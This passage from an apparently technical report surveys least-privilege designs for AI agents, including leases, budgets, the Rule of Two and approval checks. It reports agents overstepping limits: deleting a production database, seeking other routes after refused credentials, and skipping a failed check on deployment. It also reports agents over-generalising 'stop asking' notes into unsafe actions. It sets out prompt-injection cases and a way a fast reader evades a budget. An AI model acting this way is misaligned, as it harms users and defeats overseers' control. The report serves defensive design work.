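Checking each call can close this gap, provided the agent never holds the real token. Granite, built by Moazen and colleagues, does this for GitHub workflows. GitHub normally gives every step in a job the same permissions, so a step that only lists changed files may also be able to approve code. Under Granite, each step holds only an identifier, and a separate controller attaches the real token to requests that the step's policy allows. In 42 over-privileged jobs, this removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it.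 The same arrangement would suit an AI agent, but Granite protects only GitHub's built-in workflow token. The March 2025 attack on a popular workflow component, which affected an estimated 23,000 repositories, also exposed other kinds of credentials, such as API keys.

A permitted call can still have the wrong arguments. An agent may need a tool for creating issues, but an injected instruction could change the repository it posts to. The operator can set the repository in advance, or let the agent choose only from repositories that the user named.

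Restricting the data that comes back is an old idea too. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a salary file from which a program might release only averages, or only salaries under $15,000. Controlling information after its release is harder, and few systems tried in 1975. One of them, ADEPT, gave every new file the highest security classification of anything that had gone into it. An agent could treat its summaries the same way, so that a summary of private code stayed private.

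Sub-agents need narrower permissions than the agent that starts them, or delegation becomes a way around all the other limits. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority shrinks with each hand-off. They also note that delegation can branch and merge. If one sub-agent works for two others, it could hold a combination of permissions that neither of them had, so the operator also needs to check its combined permissions.

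### IntentCap: a lease for each action

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, designed IntentCap, a system built around who may supply each part of an action. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets, and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. One PDF contains hidden instructions to create the issue in an attacker's repository instead. A list of approved tools wouldn't prevent this, because the task requires creating an issue.

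IntentCap draws on four sources: the user's request, the instructions for the workflow, the descriptions of the tools, and whatever the agent finds while working. Each can fill in only certain fields. The user's request determines the destination, for instance, while the PDFs can supply table values and text for the issue. The system then works as follows:

1. A labeller marks each piece of text with its source, based on where it entered the system.
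2. Another component extracts the limits of what the user authorised, which here are two files, one repository and one issue.
3. A language model drafts a lease for the next action, filling each field from the source that owns it.
4. A checker with fixed rules compares the draft with the sources. It rejects the lease if a field came from the wrong source or if the lease goes beyond the user's request.
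5. If the lease passes, the agent creates the issue, and the lease expires after that single use.

An injected instruction may fool the model that drafts the lease, so the model plays no part in approving it. If the draft names the attacker's repository, the checker blocks the call because that name doesn't appear in the user's request. The same rule catches innocent mistakes, such as an agent mistaking a table heading for a repository name. This resembles Hardy's solution for the compiler, since the system tracks whose authority lies behind each choice.

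Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. In a separate test, it allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into one trusted pool, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%), so most of the protection comes from keeping the sources apart.

The researchers call this evaluation preliminary. An attacker can't adapt to the defence in a replay, and the researchers haven't yet tested attacks on the labelling or the drafting of leases, or measured the delay. The rules can also be too strict. If a user pastes in a colleague's email and writes "do what she asks", the system can't determine how far the email reflects the user's wishes, so the prototype won't take a destination or an approval from it. In the PDF example, hidden text might still influence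 what the agent writes in the issue, despite the rules.

### Task-based scoping: predicting permissions in advance

IntentCap decides before each action, whereas *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* evaluates a design that chooses an agent's permissions once, before the task starts. The agent gets a permission only if three layers allow it. First, a role limit caps the permissions an agent in a given department can have. A classifier then reads the task and predicts which permissions the task needs, with a higher confidence threshold for dangerous ones. Finally, fixed rules remove forbidden combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, in departments that have no business reason for both.

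The test used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. The classifier was a small language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 500 tasks and tested on the other 100. It matched Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, on overall accuracy. Training took about 14 minutes on a single graphics processor. The classifier reads the user's request and doesn't have to follow the agent's reasoning, so it may not need to improve as agents do.

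To measure the benefit, the study gave each permission 1 to 3 points for risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of those points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. On this measure, permissions by task remove about three times as much exposure as permissions by role. Forbidding certain combinations of permissions removed no further points, because the classifier never granted any of those combinations.

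However, this measure also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. In the test, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The study's standard for practical use, set before the experiments, required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that, on average, at least 90% of the granted permissions be ones the tasks needed. No version met both conditions.

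A better classifier might not solve this, because some permissions were too coarse. The permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, and it covered both harmless and highly sensitive records. The study suggests splitting it by sensitivity. The study also tested only legitimate tasks, but an attacker who can alter the task description could get the classifier to grant too much.

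### What least privilege costs

A mistaken refusal either stops the task or sends a request to a person. At the 23% rate, an agent with 200 tasks a day would produce 46 failures or requests. Users who already approve nearly everything are unlikely to examine that many requests carefully. A refusal can also lead an agent to look for another way to get access, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed.

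Other designs have had similar trouble. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier system that isolates an agent's tools from one another. It completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases when tasks needed several tools. Iyer and Babu found that their own filter was sensitive to the penalty set for risky tools. When the penalty was too low, the filter planned a short route through a dangerous tool and then withheld that tool, which blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation.

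These losses aren't inevitable. At a higher setting, Iyer and Babu's filter completed every task, and Ji and colleagues' system succeeded about as often as an unprotected agent. But both results come from benchmarks, in which the designers can label every tool in advance. A company with thousands of tools has to write and maintain those labels itself.

Delay seems to be a smaller problem. Granite lengthened each step by an average of 7.9%, and Iyer and Babu's filter used about 17% more text per task than the simpler one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* cites published response times of 0.6 to 1 second for Claude Haiku 4.5. That delay is negligible once per task, but it would add several minutes if it recurred on each of hundreds of calls.

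Another drawback is the effort of setting up permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make mistakes if they have to translate their needs into a "radically different specification language". GitHub's fine-grained tokens require some of this translation, since a user who wants a build fixed has to work out which permissions the fix requires.

### Does it make growing duties unnecessary?

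Limiting each agent to the access its task requires may not remove the need for stricter duties on agents with more access, because the operator might not know what the task requires. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs, but acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. Suppose a user asks the GitHub assistant to fix a failing build. The cause could be a typo in one file, an outdated library or an expired deployment key, and each calls for different permissions. If the operator grants enough for all three, the agent will have more than it needs.

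The alternative is to start with read access and add permissions once the agent has found the cause. Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues described in 2025, suits this approach because its policies can narrow automatically but widen only with approval. This rule follows the logic of fail-safe defaults, since a mistaken narrowing soon shows up as a blocked task, while a mistaken widening may go unnoticed. Under the same rule, an injected instruction might reduce the agent's access but couldn't expand it without someone's approval.

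Automatically narrowing an agent's permissions also has risks. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off may badly disrupt their work. An agent that loses write access halfway through a change to ten files could leave the software broken, so it may need time to finish or undo the change.

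The person who approves an agent's request for more access often knows only what the agent has told them about why it needs it. If the agent blames an expired key without checking, the approver can follow the process correctly and still grant the wrong permission. So the more access an agent requests, the more careful it should be about the reasons it gives.

The main difficulty is that the task itself may need a dangerous permission, as deleting a production database does. Moazen and colleagues rate write access to a repository's contents as a critical risk because it lets the holder change code or insert a backdoor. The GitHub assistant needs that permission to fix a build. Granite can withhold it from other steps, but can't prevent its misuse during the step that needs it. Iyer and Babu say their filter also can't prevent misuse of a risky tool once the tool is visible.

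With task-based scoping, an average of 4.85 of the original 31 points of exposure remained after the role limits and the classifier were applied. Only 0.53 of those points came from permissions the task didn't need. The rest, about 89% of the remaining exposure, came from permissions the task required, which even a perfect classifier would have to leave in place.

For access that people do need, Saltzer and Schroeder described the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. In this report's terms, a prescript is a duty. It would make sense to base an agent's duties on the access that remains after narrowing, not on everything its role might allow. Most tasks would then need only light duties, and the operator could reserve strict ones for jobs such as changing production code.

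## Measuring the authority an agent holds

If an agent's duties depend on the access it has left after narrowing, somebody has to measure that access. Counting permissions is the simplest method but a poor guide to danger. An agent with 30 permissions, each to read a public repository, can do almost no harm, while an agent with a single permission might be able to delete a production database. Counting also ignores that some permissions are more dangerous together. A better measure would rise for such combinations, and an agent couldn't keep it low by requesting access in small pieces.

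### Pricing single requests or everything held

A system can score each access as it happens, or it can give a single score to all the permissions and tools an agent holds at a given moment.

Suppose we assign each read 1 unit and each write 3, using invented values. An agent reads the issues in a public repository, reads the code in a private one, and opens a pull request on the public one. Counted separately, these requests total 5 units. Invariant Labs leaked private data through these same steps. An agent that reads the public repository's issues, reads its code, and opens a pull request with a fix also uses 5 units, but it has read nothing private. A cap low enough to stop the leak would also stop the fix, because no single request in the leak is unusual.

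If the price depends on everything the agent holds, the pull request can cost more once the agent has private code. Parkinson and colleagues favour this approach. They note that it makes an agent that assembles a dangerous combination through small requests end up paying at least as high a rate as one that asks for everything at once. It also allows the charge they want for holding unused permissions, which are free when the agent pays only for each access.

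### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known dangerous combination is the "lethal trifecta", Willison's term in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. GitHub's MCP server provided all three by itself.

The outward channel is hard to remove. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing a link for the user to click. Companies have usually fixed attacks on their own products by closing the channel the attacker used, but nobody does this for a user who connects tools from several companies.

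Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does. In Meta's example, a developer could limit an email assistant to messages from trusted senders, to a test inbox with no private data, or to drafts that a person must approve before they are sent. For a coding agent that works on a company's production systems, Meta suggests filtering what it reads by author. That wouldn't suit the GitHub assistant, which has to read strangers' bug reports, so it must give up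 either access to private data or the ability to write publicly.

The rule is a crude measure of authority, but it is easy to apply because it requires only three yes-or-no answers. It is also incomplete. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm even when an agent has no access to private data. For example, an injected instruction could make an agent vandalise a public project. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. PocketOS lost its database without any attacker, and an agent that read only trusted text could have made the same mistake while following the rule.

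### Access that counts after it ends

The GitHub assistant can still have private code in its prompt after its access to the private repository has expired. If it then asks to open a public pull request, the request could expose that code, a risk that a measure of its current access would not capture.

Parkinson and colleagues therefore make these properties "sticky". Once an agent has had access to private data, its session counts as having private data until somebody discards the agent's context. Only the owner can start a new session, so the agent can't clear its record that way, and its sub-agents inherit the record. A full context window doesn't end the session either. Agent software often responds with compaction, which Willison explains as summarising everything that came before, and the summary may contain the private data.

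Sticky properties are stricter than Meta's rule. Meta lets an agent browse the open web first and then make a one-way switch to internal systems, if the switch turns off its outside communication. This seems safe if the communication stays off, because the agent had nothing private to leak while it was browsing. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme would block the switch because the session has already had an outward channel, and the order of events makes no difference under the scheme.

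A more detailed record could allow more. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, keeps a graph of how information passes between tools and agents, including over several rounds of conversation. Its policies block some paths through the graph, permit some, and ask the user about others. No attack succeeded in their tests on two standard benchmarks. But someone has to label every tool, agent and database first, and Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy.

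### Pricing access for people

The idea of pricing access is more than twenty years old. In 2004 JASON, a secretive panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed how the military classifies information. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) reports that the rules were so rigid that people avoided them. For instance, troops in Iraq treated images from Predator drones as unclassified and protected them with improvised procedures.

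JASON argued that the government should decide how many leaks it could tolerate in a year and share information up to that limit, instead of trying to minimise risk. To do this, the government would have to measure the risk of each use of a document, as well as label the document. In JASON's example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy (Washington Times, 2004). JASON proposed charging tokens for access, with one token representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day.

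Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues noted in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007) that the panel didn't explain how to price anything else. Their system estimated the probability that an access would lead to damage and multiplied it by the value of the damage. It allowed the access if this expected damage was below a "soft boundary" and refused it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allowed the access with precautions, such as extra auditing, or charged it to the user's line of "risk credit". This middle band is an early version of rules that tighten as access becomes more dangerous. Cheng and colleagues conceded that the probabilities were guesses, but argued that every access policy rests on guesses and that theirs made them explicit.

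Two members of that team then proposed letting employees trade their risk tokens. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) argued in *Trading in Risk* that a fixed supply of tokens limits the total damage even if the prices are inaccurate, but it limits only the number of tokens people can spend. If the system underprices an access by a factor of ten, the same tokens allow ten times the damage. Molloy and colleagues also recognised that employees could hoard tokens and stop others from working.

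*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) adapts the idea for hospitals, where refusing access can endanger a patient. It cites a study of Norwegian hospitals in which staff used an emergency override for 17% of all record accesses, far too many to audit. In the paper's design, staff pay for every access from a periodic budget, and pay more if they use a broader role than they need. In one example, a task costs 10 units through a role that permits only that task and 11.5 through a role that also permits two others. An intern with 200 units a week could open a record outside his role for 35 units, five times the normal price. The price is infinite for any combination of roles that the hospital's rules forbid.

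A budget like this limits how many records a dishonest employee can copy, even when the employee's role permits more. But Salim and colleagues hadn't tested how people would respond. They worried that staff might avoid necessary access to save units, or rush to use up their units before the budget expired. A record's high price could also reveal that the patient was famous and tempt staff to look.

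Unlike a nurse, an AI agent can compare prices before every step without tiring. But the hospital scheme also relied on staff saving their units because they expected an audit if they ran out early. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't fear an audit, so software has to enforce its budget.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues combined these ideas in a proposal called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a little access, leases more when it needs it, and pays for each lease by the minute. A program called the issuer grants the leases and hands out short-lived credentials.

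In their example, a user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline, the access it always has, is reading the issues on A and D. Its envelope, the most it can lease without a change of policy, covers reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests. The ceiling is what the agent must never hold, whatever its budget: the power to delete repositories or change their settings, or all three Rule of Two properties in one session.

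The price of a lease starts with its power. Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, so each level counts for three times the one below. Power doesn't reflect secrecy, which affects the price through a multiplier instead:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − proximity to the ceiling)

Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already collected. A session with one of the three Rule of Two properties has a proximity of 1/3, so the multiplier is 1.5. With two properties, proximity is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before calculating a price.

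Repeated requests also raise the price. Each earlier request adds up to 0.25 to a repeat factor that starts at 1, and the addition halves every 30 minutes. Refused requests count as well, so an agent that keeps asking soon faces high prices. Putting these together:

cost per minute = multiplier × the sum of (power × repeat factor) over all current leases

The multiplier applies to every lease, so one new permission can make all the others count for more. If an agent holds ten read leases and then gains a second property, each of those ten leases counts for twice as much.

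A lease lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its power, which is an hour for a read and 20 minutes for a write. The agent can return a lease early so that it stops using up the budget. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a lease only if the budget could cover the agent's new total usage for ten minutes. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all authority above its baseline. If the budget is too low for a request, the owner can approve extra units for that request only.

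The agent sees how much each tool would add to its costs and how much its idle leases cost. Experiments are needed to show whether agents would respond to these prices, but the limits apply even if they don't.

### Fixing a build

Parkinson and colleagues haven't built the system. Their two worked examples come from a short simulation whose parameters they chose to make the model's behaviour visible, so the figures illustrate the model but aren't evidence that it works.

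In the first, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. Anyone can write an issue, so the baseline already includes untrusted input. The multiplier is therefore 1.5, and reading A's code counts as 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outward channel, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together then count as 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

The agent uses 9 units reading the code for six minutes and finding the fault. It then asks for write access. Because this is its second request in a short time, the total rate is 14 units a minute rather than 12. Six minutes later it pushes the fix and returns both leases, having used 93 units in total. Parkinson and colleagues compare this with requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes, which uses 240 units. The middle row below isn't in their paper but follows from the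 same formula.

| Plan | Minutes with write access | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for both at the start, keep both for 20 minutes | 20 | 240 |
| Ask for both at the start, return both after 12 minutes | 12 | 144 |
| Read first, ask to write after 6 minutes, return both after 12 | 6 | 93 |

Returning access promptly accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and waiting to ask for it accounts for the other 51. An operator could therefore get about two-thirds of the benefit without any prices, by requiring agents to return access when the work is done.

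### Stopping an injected agent

In the second example, the agent is summarising issues in D when it reads an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent starts asking for one private repository a minute. The session now has both untrusted input and private data, so the multiplier is 3. The repeat factor rises from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth, and the total rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

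Four minutes after its first request, the agent tries to open a pull request on D. This would complete the forbidden combination, so the issuer refuses. After eight repositories, the agent has too little budget left for a ninth. The issuer combines this request and the next 21 into one message to the owner, who sees that an agent meant to be summarising issues has requested 22 private repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight, after holding each for between 11 and 18 minutes. It later retries the pull request, and the issuer refuses because the session has already held private data.

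The ceiling prevented the leak, and would have done so with any budget. The budget only limited how much private code the agent could read, and that limit works only if the attacker is careless. The agent in the example keeps every repository open. By the paper's formulas, an agent that read each one for ten seconds and then gave up access to it could get through all 48 in eight minutes, using about 160 units, roughly a quarter of the budget. Because the budget is used up by the minute, a fast reader looks safer than a slow one. The hospital scheme, which deducts from the budget for every record, would have caught this.

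The formal guarantee is only that, over any period, an agent's power above its baseline, multiplied by the minutes it holds that power, can't exceed the opening budget plus refills and any extra units the owner approves. Without extra units, that allows at most 900 power-minutes in an hour, equivalent to reading 15 repositories for the whole hour. The multiplier and repeat factor make the real figure lower, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that these factors don't strengthen the guarantee. Any enforced budget would provide a similar guarantee.

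### Four assumptions

The first assumption behind the guarantees is that the issuer controls every route by which the agent can act. This is the most demanding of the four assumptions, because the issuer can count only the access it has granted. An issuer that didn't know about PocketOS's forgotten token would have recorded no authority above the baseline, even though the agent could delete the production database. Tokens stored inside tools cause the same problem, as do other programs that the agent can get to act for it. An operator can reduce this unrecorded authority by keeping real tokens out of the agent's environment, as Granite does for GitHub workflows, but must first find those tokens.

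The ceiling also depends on every tool having the right labels. If somebody labels a tool as having no outward channel when it can load images from the web, the ceiling will permit the combination it is meant to prevent. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose labels from a tool's description and code, and conventional software could check them against the tool's permissions. Where the code is available, the software could also test whether the tool can reach the network.

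Credentials must also stop working when their leases end. GitHub's short-lived tokens last an hour, so a 20-minute write lease would need a way to cancel the token early or an intermediary that stops forwarding the agent's requests. Even then, cancellation takes time to spread, and requests already under way will finish. The remaining assumption, that the baseline satisfies the ceiling, is easier to check because the baseline seldom changes.

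### What the budget can't do

Some harm happens too quickly for a budget to prevent it. At a power of 9 and a multiplier of 3, the nine seconds that PocketOS's agent took would use about 4 of the 600 units. An agent can leak a secret just as fast. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the ceiling exclude any authority whose misuse nobody can undo, or that a person approve each use.

An injected agent can also waste the budget on purpose. At 5 units a minute, an empty budget takes two hours to refill, during which the agent may be unable to do legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues class this as a loss of availability, not a safety failure, and note that running out of budget during a simple task is a useful warning. But losing write access halfway through a change can itself cause damage.

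The ceiling also blocks some honest work. A user who wants to move private code into a public project needs an agent with access to private data and an outward channel. In the worked example, the agent already counts as exposed to untrusted input because it can read issues, even if it never opens one. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent must read the same private code there. The user would have to approve an exception each time, or use a trusted process to clean the code and hand it to a separate session. This is a lot of work for a common task, and users who face it often may turn the system off, much as the soldiers in JASON's report avoided the classification rules.

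### Counting sub-agents and computing power

Two agents that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Ji and colleagues describe the same problem on Android phones, where an app that can read Gmail credentials passes them to another app that has internet access. Neither app could have stolen the credentials alone. Elastic least privilege deals with this by giving an agent and its sub-agents one budget and one record of sticky properties. If the record includes untrusted input and a sub-agent reads private code, the others can't write to a public repository. This could block sub-agents that have never exchanged information, whereas a system that traced messages between them might let them proceed. The shared record also can't follow data that an agent passes to somebody else's agent, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how budgets should work when agents belong to different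 owners.

A shared budget still doesn't reflect the number of workers. Suppose an agent has a 20-minute lease to write to one repository and starts nine sub-agents that use the same lease. Ten workers can now make changes, but the amount counted against the budget stays the same. If each sub-agent took out its own lease on that repository, the formula would include ten leases and add a penalty for repeated requests, even though the group could reach nothing more than it could with one shared lease. The measure therefore depends on how the software issues credentials, when it should depend on what the group can do.

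The same weakness appears when an agent gets more computing power. An agent that runs ten times faster needs its leases for about a tenth of the time, so the same work uses about a tenth as much of its budget. The agent can then perform roughly ten times as many operations within that budget, while the measured exposure for each task falls.

One remedy is to limit the number of operations as well as the time. A lease might allow five changes to one repository within 20 minutes, shared among all the sub-agents, so that adding workers or speeding them up would not raise the total. IntentCap's single-use leases are the strictest version of this. The limit should reflect what each operation can do, since five typo corrections are not equivalent to five new releases. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal, the Irreversibility Budget, that deducts an amount for each effect according to the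 loss that would remain afterwards. Deductions like these would account for the fast reader and the ten workers, while a deduction for each minute would still account for unused permissions.

Computing power that an agent spends on thinking is harder to include, because it may not lead to any more operations. It could help the agent avoid mistakes or find a forgotten token that the issuer never counted. Neither effect changes what the agent's known permissions allow, so it makes more sense to treat extra thinking time as a change in capability and retest the agent with the larger allowance. Adding it to the authority score would hide whether authority or capability had changed.

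## Which duties can grow: asking, checking, undoing and reporting

Some of an agent's access will still be dangerous after an operator has narrowed it, and duties have to cover that part. The five main candidates are asking before acting, checking the target and the effect, preferring actions that someone can undo, reporting, and giving back authority that the agent no longer needs. The table applies each one to the GitHub assistant at two levels of authority. At the low level, the assistant summarises issues with a read-only token for one public repository. At the high level, it can push code to the main branch, from which new versions go out to customers automatically.

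| Duty | Reading issues in one repository | Pushing to the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Start at once, unless the request is unclear | Show the user the change and wait |
| Check | Match the repository's name to the request | Also run the tests and find out what a push will release |
| Keep it reversible | Nothing to undo | Work on a separate branch and know how to roll back a release |
| Report | The summary, plus anything it couldn't open | Every change, every failing or skipped test, and how to reverse the change |
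| Give back | Let the token expire | Return write access once the fix is in |

Some of these duties grow without any change to the rule. "Ask before doing anything you can't undo" applies at both levels, but an assistant with a read-only token will almost never have to ask. For other duties, such as checking, the rule has to depend on what the agent can access.

### Asking before acting

An agent should ask when an action is hard to reverse, affects other people or goes beyond what the user named. Anthropic built similar triggers into Claude Code's automatic check, which has more than twenty default rules against things like destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review. Anthropic says the check interprets the user's words narrowly, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

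Asking for approval interrupts work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval. At ten seconds each, the approvals would take two hours, and an agent running overnight would have to wait for someone to respond.

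Too many questions also make people less safe, because frustrated users turn the questions off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### What a user's approval is worth

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts comes from a March 2026 Anthropic article, which doesn't give the number of prompts or users the rate is based on. By August, Anthropic reported 97%.

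Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic separately measured how often people approve a dangerous prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

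Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But 17% is already very low, so cutting the number of prompts wouldn't be enough by itself.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a company's own engineers. The study also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the dangerous commands weren't subtle. Real users may do better, but they would have to do about five times better to catch two dangerous commands in three. If the $5 check in the earlier invented example were as unreliable as the testers, it would pay for itself only when the possible loss exceeded about $37,000.

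People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over design and not safety, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans. An assistant with write access could therefore ask once about its whole plan for fixing the build, including the repository and branch, and ask again only if it needs to depart from the plan.

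### Fewer questions and better ones

Letting an agent keep the permissions it regularly needs can reduce requests. Parkinson and colleagues suggest auditing past leases to find these permissions. A permission is a candidate for the baseline if the agent has needed it in enough of its recent tasks, and a permission the agent doesn't use is a candidate for removal. The owner decides on each change, because frequent use doesn't show that the agent can safely hold a permission all the time.

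Batching can make requests more informative as well as less frequent. In the earlier injection example, one request to read a private repository might look routine, but 22 in a single message don't. A harmful request could also go unnoticed among many harmless ones in a batch, so the riskiest requests should be listed first.

An agent hijacked by prompt injection can write a persuasive reason for anything. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the software that issues credentials to write the explanation owners see, using facts it already has: the task, the permissions requested, and whether the session has touched private data or untrusted text. They propose user studies to measure how often owners would still approve malicious requests.

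Anthropic's automatic check follows the same principle. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. When Anthropic added these, the check did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. But without them, the check can't distinguish a job ID the agent looked up from one the agent invented.

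The check also sometimes misjudges consent. It missed 17% of 52 such actions, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, uses a second agent to judge actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of 720 such actions. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times, so users had to answer three questions instead of 720.

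Trajectory Labs tested both companies' checks against prompt injection in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%. None of the 720 attacks on Claude models with Anthropic's check succeeded, but those models resisted nearly all attacks even without it, so the test shows little about what the check adds.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own testers caught so little. Reviewing an occasional major change is very different from clicking through dozens of prompts. An operator could use automatic checks at every level of authority and reserve human review for the highest.

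### Permission to stop asking

Users can also avoid prompts by telling an agent to stop asking. That may be sensible for the task at hand, but many agents now keep notes between sessions, so the instruction can carry over to later tasks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent carries such a note into a more dangerous task.

Each agent first did one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the simulated user objected in one of six ways, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, looking around would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, the agent could discover the problem by running an optional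 check, without involving the user. A model rated the stakes out of ten, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes also made the agents skip checks they could have run themselves, although users had only told them to stop asking.

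Part of the problem is how agents write notes. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", without mentioning the chore. A model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the original instruction. But better notes would be only a partial solution, because the two models still acted unsafely in 10–60% of runs when given the full transcript instead.

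Liang and colleagues mostly tested Claude models, on short tasks designed to expose this failure, so the rates in ordinary use may be much lower. Memory wasn't the only cause, because even without it Sonnet 5 acted unsafely 33% of the time on tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions.

If the user gave up the right to be asked when little was at stake, that waiver should lapse when the agent's authority rises. Since agents are bad at remembering a waiver's limits, the harness should record which permissions the waiver covers and start asking again when the agent gains others. For example, if the user said "no need to check with me" while the GitHub assistant was labelling issues, that waiver wouldn't cover the assistant's first push to the main branch.

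### Checking the target and the effect

How much an agent should check depends on its access. If its token covers one repository, getting the name wrong produces an error message, but if it covers 50, the agent may change the wrong project. Each additional repository is another one the agent could change by mistake, so it has more to check before writing.

In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent understood the command but hadn't established which branches the user meant.

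The effect of a command can also depend on its target. A push that may be routine for a private repository leaks the code if the repository is public. Anthropic's automatic check therefore looks up whether a destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also looks at what would be lost. In another incident, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The check caught this by comparing the role's permissions with the request.

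Checks are easier to add than questions to a person because they mostly use computing time. They can require more access, though. For example, the GitHub assistant can't tell what a push will release unless it can read the deployment settings. Read access to those settings is usually worth granting, unless they contain passwords.

An agent also has to stop when a check fails. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. After a failed check, an agent should ask the user again before continuing, even if the user approved the plan earlier.

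### Preferring what someone can undo

If two routes reach the same goal, an agent should take the one that is easier to reverse. For the GitHub assistant, this means putting a fix on a separate branch and opening a pull request, which might add a few minutes and some clutter. The benefit is greatest when the agent has a lot of authority. But a command that looks reversible may have effects that can't be undone. If the assistant reverts a faulty change to the main branch, that doesn't undo what the faulty version already did to customers' data.

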